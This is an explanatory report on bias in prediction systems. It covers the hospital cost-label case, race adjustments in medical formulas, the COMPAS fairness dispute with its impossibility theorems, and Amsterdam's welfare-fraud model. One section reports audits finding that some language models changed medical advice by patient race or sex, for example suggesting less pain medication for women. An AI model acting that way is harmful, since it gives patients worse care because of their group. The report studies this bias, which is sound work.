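Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. But the selected patients accounted for less of the total spending, which matters to a hospital whose main aim is to save money.

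The paper's best-known estimate is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual illness, which no software can know in advance, and it exchanged patients in only one direction. The 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

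Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled as many people from each band of scores, but at random, 18.3% would have been Black. If it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health from each band, 26.9% would have been Black. The Home Office relies on a similar human check to catch errors in police face searches.

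The researchers then took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and kept the rest of the system the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The researchers describe this as a first step towards a better product. The result is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias, but it also shows that a much better label can still leave some bias.

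### When including race helps

Many medical formulas do use race, and doctors disagree about whether to remove it. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) shows how including race can benefit Black patients. The researchers predicted who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. A family history of the disease normally signals a higher risk, but medical records capture it less reliably for Black patients, who may not know their history or may never have been asked. In the study, white people who reported a family history had 74% higher odds of cancer than other white people, while a reported family history made no difference for Black people.

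A race-blind score gives the absence of a family history the same weight for everyone, and in this study it underestimated Black participants' risk. Black people were 69% of the participants, and including race corrected the underestimate, raising their share of the higher-scoring half from 66.1% to 74.4%. A rule requiring race-blind scores would have forbidden this correction. The gain in accuracy was small, though. Given one person who developed cancer and one who did not, the race-blind score was higher for the person who developed cancer 60.6% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the race-aware score.

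Manski argues that leaving race out of risk formulas harms patients of every race, because they and their doctors then make choices using worse estimates. He thinks those who want it removed should have to show a social benefit that outweighs this harm. Khor and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, describe the opposing concerns that including race means judging individuals by the average of their group, and that it can make a social category look like a biological one.

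Including race may also bring only a modest benefit even when it clearly improves the estimates. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) found that a race-blind model underestimated minority patients' risk of diabetes, and that including race fixed this. But assuming screening costs $100, the improvement was worth only about $1.50 per person. A better estimate changes a decision only when it moves someone across the threshold for screening, and for people near that threshold the costs and benefits of screening are nearly equal.

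The best-known case for removing race from a medical formula concerns kidneys. Doctors estimate kidney function from the amount of creatinine, a breakdown product of muscle, in the blood. Older formulas gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same creatinine, because earlier studies suggested that Black people naturally have more of it. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a review of such formulas, calls the biological justification for this adjustment particularly tenuous. According to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, patients need an estimate below 20 to earn priority on the transplant waiting list. For example, if the adjustment raised a Black patient's estimate from 18 to 21, she could not earn priority until her kidneys got worse.

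Two American kidney organisations recommended dropping the race adjustment in 2021, according to UCSF's *For Black Patients, Nixing ‘Race Adjustment’ May Improve Kidney Transplant Odds* (2022). In 2023 the national transplant network told hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost. Boston Medical Center reported that more than 21,000 candidates gained an average of 1.7 years of waiting time, and that the change was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. HealthDay (2026) describes the study behind these figures as quasi-experimental, so other changes during the same period may have contributed to the increase in transplants.

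Lung specialists still disagree about whether their formulas should account for race. In 2023, their European and American societies endorsed race-neutral formulas, which are expected to improve the diagnosis of lung disease in Black people. Wallbanks (2026), in *Reply to Cooper and Stanojevic*, accepts that the old formulas have a racist history but questions whether medicine is ready to ignore physiological differences related to ancestry.

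A general rule for or against using race as an input would get some of these cases wrong. Including race works best when the label is sound, as a cancer diagnosis largely is, and the other inputs are less reliable for one group. It cannot correct a bad label. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, describe a diabetes model that used race but was trained on doctors' diagnoses instead of blood tests. It underestimated everyone's risk, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

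### Whether language models change their medical advice

Researchers usually test language models for bias by submitting the same medical case several times and changing only the patient's stated race or sex, or a name that suggests either. This can detect disparate treatment, but it would have missed the bias in the cost-based score, which did not use race as an input. It also won't detect errors that arise because one group's medical records are less complete.

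Most of the evidence in 2025 pointed to bias. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports a test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 versions of the patient's background. The models sometimes changed their advice on urgency, tests and treatment depending on that background. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (Saravi, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) reports that they more often recommended invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. In other tests, *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that Qwen, a Chinese model, suggested women needed less pain medication.

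Tests published in 2026 found smaller effects or none. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave pain cases to 17 models. They also resubmitted identical cases to measure how often a model's answer changed at random, since auditors who ignore this randomness can mistake it for bias. Changing the patient's race or sex altered answers only slightly more often than resubmitting the same case. Of 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient, none remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. A more lenient correction, applied within each model, left six significant differences, all of them higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients.

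On the 50 clinician-written cases, the test could rule out differences in pain ratings much larger than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, but for some models it could not rule out differences of up to 16 percentage points in how often they offered opioids. Two much older models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, had treated patients significantly differently by race and sex on the same cases. The newer models seem better at this task, although the test used only one form of question and most of its proprietary models were small or older.

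*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect of race or sex on how urgently OpenAI's health service told people to seek care, but the test was too small to rule one out. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, and the results are compatible with anything from an 8-point advantage for Black patients to a 14-point disadvantage. A clearer problem was that the service underrated 52% of emergencies overall.

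Saravi and colleagues found systematic differences in the treatment that three models recommended for 705 dental X-rays. GPT-5.4 recommended slightly more invasive treatment for Hispanic patients, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for Black patients. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recommendations varied with both race and sex. The shifts were tiny. The one for Hispanic patients was about 0.05 of a step on a five-step scale, the equivalent of one patient in 20 moving up a step. Nobody checked which recommendations were correct, so we don't know whether the changes would make anyone's care worse.

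In both the dental and pain tests, the choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's race or sex did. The three models' diagnoses of the same X-rays agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. In the pain cases, between 6% and 93% of answers recommended the higher opioid dose for the same white male patients, depending on the model and its settings.

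## The COMPAS dispute: why fairness measures conflict

Most of the hospital score's bias disappeared when its manufacturer tried a better label. The COMPAS dispute, the best-known argument about fairness in prediction, is harder to settle. The two sides used the same records and largely agreed on the numbers, but they disagreed about which numbers show bias.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a program that many American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It scores each person from one to ten, using a questionnaire about earlier arrests, crime among friends and family, employment, housing, drug use and personality. The questionnaire has no question about race. In 2016 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, and published its method as *How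 We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that it was not biased.

### What each side measured

ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida. They kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial and matched them to court and jail records. They counted someone as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. They treated any score of five or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a flag. They had two full years of records for 7,214 people, most of them Black or white.

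| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flags that were right | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's case rests on two error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it was much more likely to rate white defendants low risk. Criminal history explains only part of the disparity. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

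Northpointe based its reply on the last row. A judge could trust a flag about equally for Black and white defendants, and if anything slightly more for Black defendants.

The two sides divided the same mistakes by different totals. COMPAS flagged 805 Black defendants who did not reoffend. ProPublica divided them by the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, which gives 45%. Northpointe's measure divides them by the 2,174 Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged, so 37% of the flags were wrong and 63% were right. For white defendants, 349 mistakes are 23% of the people who did not reoffend but 41% of the people flagged. The denominator therefore determines which group has the higher error rate, and the two rates are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, which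 would make COMPAS look worse for white defendants.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified an error in how ProPublica built its two-year sample, which inflated the overall reoffending rate to 45.1%, when it should have been 36.2%. The error has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the main finding stands, but it makes the flags look more reliable than they were. With the corrected reoffending rate and the same error rates, about 52% of flags would have been right, compared with 61% in the published figures. Northpointe also complained that ProPublica used different samples for different calculations. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that one of its methods accounts for time and could therefore include people with a shorter follow-up.

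### The measures defined

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness measures. COMPAS fails demographic parity, which requires equal flag rates across groups, because it flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants. The impact ratios in New York City's bias audits are based on the same comparison. COMPAS also fails equalised odds, because its false positive and false negative rates both differ by race. But it comes close to predictive parity, since 63% of its flags were correct for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

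Calibration requires that, at every score, the same share of each group goes on to have the outcome. A stricter version also requires that share to match the score, so that 30% of the people given a 30% risk reoffend.

A system can fail predictive parity even if it is calibrated, which is like satisfying predictive parity at each score separately. Suppose that, among both men and women, half of those who score six reoffend and 80% of those who score ten do. If most of the flagged men scored ten and most of the flagged women scored six, a larger share of the flagged men would reoffend, even though each score meant the same for both sexes.

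COMPAS is approximately calibrated by race but not by sex. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) found that fewer than half of the Broward County women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with over 60% of the men. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. Northpointe sells a version for women, but Broward County did not use it. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, which a rule requiring scores to ignore sex would forbid. The state's Supreme Court approved the practice in 2016, reasoning that it makes the scores more accurate.

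Two further definitions concern individuals. Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2012, requires a system to give similar people similar predictions. This is hard to apply because someone has to decide what makes two people similar. If similar means equally likely to reoffend, fairness depends on how accurate the score is. If it means having the same criminal record, fairness depends on whether the police record everyone's crimes equally.

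Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's prediction would have been the same if that person had belonged to a different group. Deleting race from the inputs is not enough to ensure this. If a Black defendant had been white, he might have grown up in another neighbourhood and had fewer arrests, and those facts affect his score. To apply the definition, developers need a theory of what race causes, which they cannot get from data alone. Some philosophers doubt that it makes sense to ask what would have happened if a person had belonged to a different group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a hiring program that favours people who studied mathematics. If being steered towards mathematics is part of what being male means in a society, nobody can imagine changing an applicant's sex while holding everything else fixed.

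### Why the error rates had to differ

COMPAS could not have satisfied both ProPublica's and Northpointe's measures of fairness. Chouldechova proved this with an equation that links the false positive rate (FPR) to the base rate (p), the share of flags that are right (positive predictive value, or PPV) and the false negative rate (FNR).

Take a group of N people. Of these, pN reoffend and (1−p)N do not. The system catches a share 1−FNR of the reoffenders, so the number of correct flags is (1−FNR) × pN. For every PPV correct flags there are 1−PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is the number of correct flags multiplied by (1−PPV)/PPV. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1−p)N people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

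FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two terms are the same for both groups, but the first term differs unless their base rates are equal. When the base rates differ, the false positive rates must therefore differ too, as long as the system makes some correct flags and some wrong ones.

In an invented example, 50% of one group and 30% of another reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people the system flags go on to reoffend, and the system misses 40% of reoffenders.

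| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Group A has more reoffenders, so the system flags more of its members. The same share of flags is wrong in both groups, so more people are wrongly flagged in Group A. Group A also has fewer people who do not reoffend, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

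Developers can choose which measure differs between the groups. If they lowered Group A's false positive rate to 17% and kept 60% of its flags correct, the system would miss 74% of Group A's reoffenders, compared with 40% of Group B's. Alternatively, they could make both error rates equal across the groups, but then flags would be correct 78% of the time in Group A and 60% in Group B. A judge would then have good reason to take a flag more seriously for a Group A defendant, and many people would call that bias too. Chouldechova tentatively prefers this last option because the others reduce the burden on one set of people, such as those who do not reoffend, and can increase it on another.

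She also shows how the unequal rates would affect defendants if courts based sentences on the scores. If a flag added 12 months to a sentence, then by ProPublica's figures, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants. This difference would arise without anyone choosing it, even though the flags would be about equally reliable for both groups.

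Demographic parity also conflicts with the other measures. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows that when base rates differ, a system can combine it with equalised odds only if it flags reoffenders and everyone else at the same rate, which makes the flag useless. A system can combine it with predictive parity, but will then catch a smaller share of reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate. With base rates of 50% and 30%, a system that caught 90% of the reoffenders in the second group could catch only 54% in the first. Even a program that predicted reoffending perfectly would fail demographic parity, since it would flag 50% of one group and 30% of the other.

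### The general theorem

Chouldechova's result concerns flags. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group (in the stricter version), the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. The last two apply the idea of equalised odds to scores. No method can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

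The proof starts with calibration, which means that a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Suppose that in both groups the average score is x for reoffenders and y for everyone else. A group's overall average is then px + (1−p)y. Setting this equal to p and rearranging gives p/(1−p) = y/(1−x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 1 and y is 0.

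When base rates are equal, scores can meet all three conditions, but they won't necessarily do so. One way to meet them is to give everybody the same score, which wouldn't help a judge distinguish between defendants. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, whether by software or by a judge estimating risks in her head.

Changing the data until base rates match doesn't solve the problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers resampled hiring records to equalise the groups' base rates. The groups then appeared equal on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers checked the result against data from an audit study.

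### How close a system can come

Both results concern exact equality, which few people would insist on. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed groups to differ by a few percentage points on each measure. With a margin of five points and base rates less than 20 points apart, they found many combinations of error rates that come close to satisfying both equalised odds and predictive parity. If equal overall accuracy replaces predictive parity as a requirement, their formula implies that the conflict disappears once the margin is at least half the gap in base rates.

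Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that a system can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The two papers are consistent because "close" can include fairly large gaps in practice.

Chouldechova's equation allows such a compromise in Broward County. With the base rates there, a system could have false positive rates of 24% for white defendants and 29% for Black defendants, false negative rates of 45% and 50%, and flags that are right 60% and 65% of the time, so every gap would be five points or less. The figures for white defendants would be about the same as under COMPAS. But the system would miss half of the Black reoffenders, compared with 28% under COMPAS, and the obvious way to achieve these rates is to set a higher threshold for Black defendants, which means the court would treat people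 differently by race to make its errors more equal.

Bell and colleagues also looked for compromises in 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets. They often found one when the base rates were within ten percentage points of each other. They found none for a German-language exam in Ukraine, where 27% of rural students and 9% of urban students had the outcome being predicted. Dividing people by both race and sex makes compromises rarer, because the gaps between the smaller groups are at least as wide as those between the larger ones.

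These searches show less than the paper's title suggests, because the researchers already knew the outcomes when they looked for a set of people whose selection would have been fair. A developer has to choose people before anyone knows what they will do, and a fair selection may exist that no model can find. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) comes closer to a practical method. It adjusts a model's outputs to come close to satisfying all three of demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity, and reports little loss of performance.

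The impossibility results do not justify a large gap in error rates between groups. If a system's false positive rates are 45% for one group and 23% for another, its developers can often narrow the difference, and the useful question is how much accuracy or equality of treatment they would give up to do it.

### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

Some critics think ProPublica chose the wrong measure. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden imagines a program that predicts coin tosses. Each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random into one of two rooms. The program reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half.

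Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has ten people with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30% in Room A and 40% in Room B, and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%. Predictive parity fails too, since predictions of heads are right 75% of the time in Room A and 60% in Room B. Nobody is treated unfairly because of their room. The program makes more mistakes about Room B because the coins there have closer to a 50% chance of landing heads. Hedden considers 11 measures and concludes that none of them, except possibly calibration, is a requirement of fairness.

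In a related argument, Corbett-Davies and Goel say that a fair court applies one risk threshold to everyone, detaining defendants above it and releasing the rest. If more members of one group are above the threshold, that group's error rates will differ from those of other groups even though everyone faces the same rule. Equalising the rates means setting different thresholds for different groups. In their example, based on the risk of violent crime in Broward County, society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, so the threshold is 25%. Equal false positive rates would require thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants, so the court would detain a white defendant with a 20% risk but release a Black defendant with a 30% risk.

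They add that a lower false positive rate can result from practices that harm the group. In their data, a court could lower the rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants by using such poor information about Black defendants that their scores were hardly better than guesses. Prosecutors could also lower it by charging many more Black people with minor drug offences. Most of these new defendants would be low risk and go free, so the number of wrongful detentions would stay the same while the number of defendants who do not reoffend would rise.

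These are good reasons not to treat a gap in error rates as proof of bias, but they do not show that the gap is harmless. Corbett-Davies and Goel assume that a wrongful detention harms everyone equally, and they accept that different thresholds might be justified if it does not. A family with no savings, for example, may lose its home when a parent spends a month in jail. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks courts should set different thresholds where mistakes harm one group more.

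Hedden's rooms also differ from races in ways that may matter. People were assigned to them at random, and being in Room B does not affect anyone's coin. *People are not coins*, a reply summarised by one of its authors (Hertweck 2023), argues that morally distinct kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. The encyclopedia raises a specific worry about real groups, which is that living in a poor neighbourhood predicts reoffending, so a poor person who will not reoffend has trouble showing that she differs from her neighbours. A high false positive rate means that many people are in her position. Hedden allows that a gap between groups may be evidence of unfairness somewhere, and it seems best treated as a reason to check the threshold, the inputs and the label.

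Calibration cannot show that a score is fair either. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants and so scores everyone by postcode alone. If Black and white borrowers in the same area default equally often, the scores are calibrated. The bank can still turn away reliable Black borrowers in areas with many defaults, because it ignores the incomes and credit histories that would have shown they were reliable.

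Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, challenges the usual argument for calibration, that it makes a score mean the same thing whoever receives it. Everyone belongs to many groups, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for all of them. COMPAS scores, for example, are roughly calibrated by race but not by sex, so a judge cannot tell from calibration by race what a Black woman's score of seven means. Hu's argument also applies to other group measures, and it limits what satisfying any of them can guarantee for an individual.

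In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) try to avoid the conflict by weakening calibration. Their replacement, Spanning, keeps some of calibration's useful properties and is compatible with equalised odds in nontrivial cases. The theorem still rules out full calibration in those cases, so it is debatable whether Spanning keeps enough of what made calibration attractive.

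### When the base rates come from arrests

Every figure in the dispute so far uses new arrests to measure new crimes. FBI statistics for 2015, which Chouldechova cites, show that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. Some of the people ProPublica counted as wrongly flagged had probably committed another crime without being caught.

If the police catch every group's offenders equally often, measuring reoffending by arrests makes the figures less accurate but need not favour either race. If they don't, the fairness measures can mislead. Suppose that 50 people reoffend in each of two groups of 100. The police arrest 40 of the 50 in the first group and 25 in the second, so the recorded base rates are 40% and 25%. A program that predicted arrests perfectly would flag those 40 people in the first group and those 25 in the second. Measured against arrests, it would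 have no false positives or false negatives, so it would satisfy equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration. But it would flag 80% of the first group's reoffenders and 50% of the second's.

Using arrests to measure reoffending is the same kind of fault as using cost to measure illness in the hospital score, and it weakens Northpointe's defence in particular. If the police were more likely to catch Black reoffenders than white ones, arrest records would miss a larger share of the reoffending by flagged white defendants than by flagged Black defendants, and the flags would only appear to be equally reliable for both groups.

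How far this happened depends on the offence. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that Black and Hispanic Americans who commit drug crimes are substantially more likely to be arrested than white Americans who do the same. Arrests for violence seem less distorted, because their racial pattern resembles what victims report and what offenders say about themselves. The researchers therefore suggest predicting violent arrests instead of all arrests. That would improve the label but not end the conflict between the measures. In Broward County, the police arrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for a later violent offence, a larger relative gap than for all crimes.

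Arrests are also a problem as an input, since the COMPAS questionnaire covers earlier arrests. Including race can correct this if the label is sound, as with family history in the cancer scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a model that includes defendants' race can learn to put less weight on a Black defendant's old drug arrests.

Even when measured accurately, differences in reoffending rates reflect earlier discrimination in housing, schools and work, as Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge. They think it is misleading to call a program unfair for recording those differences correctly, and would prefer that governments reduce the differences directly. Under this report's definitions, such a program has social bias but no statistical bias.

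### Compared with judges

If courts stopped using COMPAS, judges would have to predict reoffending unaided, and the impossibility results apply to their predictions too. Chouldechova cites decades of research in which statistical tools tended to be more accurate than professionals' judgement. COMPAS itself is not very accurate, however. In ProPublica's analysis, it correctly ranked a pair of defendants by risk about 64% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Northpointe's own rule of thumb for satisfactory accuracy is 70%.

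Comparing judges with software is difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2017 study by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues, addressed this problem using bail decisions in New York City. Cases there reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was known, and had a model choose which of them to jail until the overall jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. Their simulations suggested that the model could reduce missed court dates by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to about 42% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. They also suggested that it could make such gains while reducing racial disparities in who was jailed.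 Missed court dates are also a better outcome to predict than arrests, because courts record who failed to appear.

That was a simulation in which the model made the decisions. In real courts, judges usually receive a score or a recommendation and can ignore it. The economist Alex Albright studied bail recommendations based on risk scores and found that judges demanded cash bail when the tool had not recommended it more often for Black defendants than for white ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Even a score with balanced error rates could have unequal effects if judges overrode it more often for one group.

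Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, concludes more broadly that the statistical properties of an algorithm have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. A court that wants to know whether it uses bail risk scores fairly therefore has to record both how often the scores are wrong and whom its judges detain after seeing them.

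## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud model

Courts were already using COMPAS when ProPublica checked it for bias. Officials in Amsterdam tried to deal with bias before they used Smart Check, a model they began building in 2019 to choose which welfare applications the city should investigate. They picked a fairness measure, found that the model failed it, corrected the model, and then used it to score live applications.

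Amsterdam had reason to be cautious. In 2019 it emerged that the Dutch government had been using an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations pushed families into debt and some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. In Rotterdam, another algorithm ranked welfare recipients by factors such as their clothing and how well they spoke Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

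Amsterdam gave three news organisations, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw, unusual access to its project. Their main story appears in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the technical findings are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and officials ran them and sent back the totals. The city could not reproduce every figure when it reran parts of its own analysis, but Lighthouse found the results substantively the same.

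### The model and its fairness measure

Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker who reads each new welfare application and decides whether to pass it to investigators. Investigators don't automatically refuse these applications, but they can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said that more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year. People who are overpaid have to return the money, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable residents out of debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

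The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so staff could see what raised or lowered a score. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

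The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether the case had been worth investigating. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. The cases were also unrepresentative, because caseworkers had already picked them out as suspicious. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of the people they dealt with.

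The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and their representatives, opposed it. The developers dropped age and several other inputs in response to the council's criticism, but the council still wanted the project stopped.

The city chose to measure fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags, which Lighthouse calls the "false positive share". The false positive rate differs because it is calculated only among people whose applications did not merit investigation. Lighthouse's figures for the first version of the model show that this difference matters.

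| First version of Smart Check | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among people who had given no cause for investigation, they were 1.7 times as likely. The gap looks smaller by the city's measure because a larger share of non-Dutch applications counted as worth investigating in the data (about 60%, against 47%, calculated from the table), which left fewer people whom the model could wrongly flag. By the measure in the table's last row, Dutch applicants fared worse, and the COMPAS dispute involved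 the same conflict between measures. The city rejected that measure on the grounds that it measured efficiency. It wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, and its own measure does count that burden, but equal results on it would not have given innocent people in each group the same chance of avoiding a wrongful flag.

### Three places to correct bias

Developers can correct a model before, during or after training. Before training, they change the data. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes four ways to do this: deleting the protected characteristic and the inputs most closely correlated with it, changing some of the labels, giving some cases more weight than others, or duplicating some cases and discarding others.

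Developers can correct for bias during training by changing what counts as a good model. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, gives the example of adding a penalty for errors about people with a migration background. Developers can also train a second model to guess each person's group from the first model's predictions, then adjust the first model until the second guesses badly. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of correction during training.

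After training, developers can adjust a model's outputs without changing the model itself, for instance by setting a lower threshold for job applicants over 50. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* notes that these methods don't require the dataset or the training program, so an organisation that has bought a finished product can use them.

Most research on reducing bias in classifiers has focused on the training stage. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) surveyed 341 publications, of which 212 covered methods applied during training, 123 before it and 56 after it, with some covering more than one stage. Few Dutch public bodies seem to use these methods. Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in and around the Dutch public sector, and none reported using them. Several were reluctant to, and the interviewees preferred to find and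 address the cause of a disparity.

Amsterdam did use one, reweighting, which corrects the data before training. Each past case gets a weight that depends on its group and its label:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The top of the fraction is how common that combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it is in the data. Suppose a city has 1,000 past cases, and caseworkers flagged 200 of the 400 people in group A and 150 of the 600 in group B, or 35% of people overall. The weight for a flagged person in group A is 0.4 × 0.35 / 0.2, or 0.7.

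| | Past cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, flagged | 200 | 0.70 | 140 |
| Group A, not flagged | 200 | 1.30 | 260 |
| Group B, flagged | 150 | 1.40 | 210 |
| Group B, not flagged | 450 | 0.87 | 390 |

Weighting changes the flag rates from 50% in group A and 25% in group B to 35% in both (140 out of 400 and 210 out of 600). In training, a mistake about a flagged person in group B now counts twice as much as one about a flagged person in group A. An input that was useful only because it indicated someone's group no longer helps predict the label. The developers need to know people's groups to calculate the weights, but the finished model doesn't use them.

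Reweighting adjusts for the difference in rates regardless of its cause. If caseworkers flagged 200 members of group A, 50 of them out of prejudice, it gives all 200 the same lower weight, including the 150 whom caseworkers had good reason to flag. Weerts makes this point about hiring, where an employer may suspect that prejudice affected past decisions without knowing which CVs it affected, so equalising the numbers may or may not help the right people.

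The formula also equalises flag rates, whereas Amsterdam was judging its model by wrongful flags. Reducing one gap may reduce the other, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Saini and colleagues compared the standard weights with weights found by trial and error on 11 datasets. The trial-and-error weights gave the best results on the most datasets when the goal was demographic parity, and how much they helped depended strongly on which fairness measure the researchers chose.

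### What the tests and the pilot found

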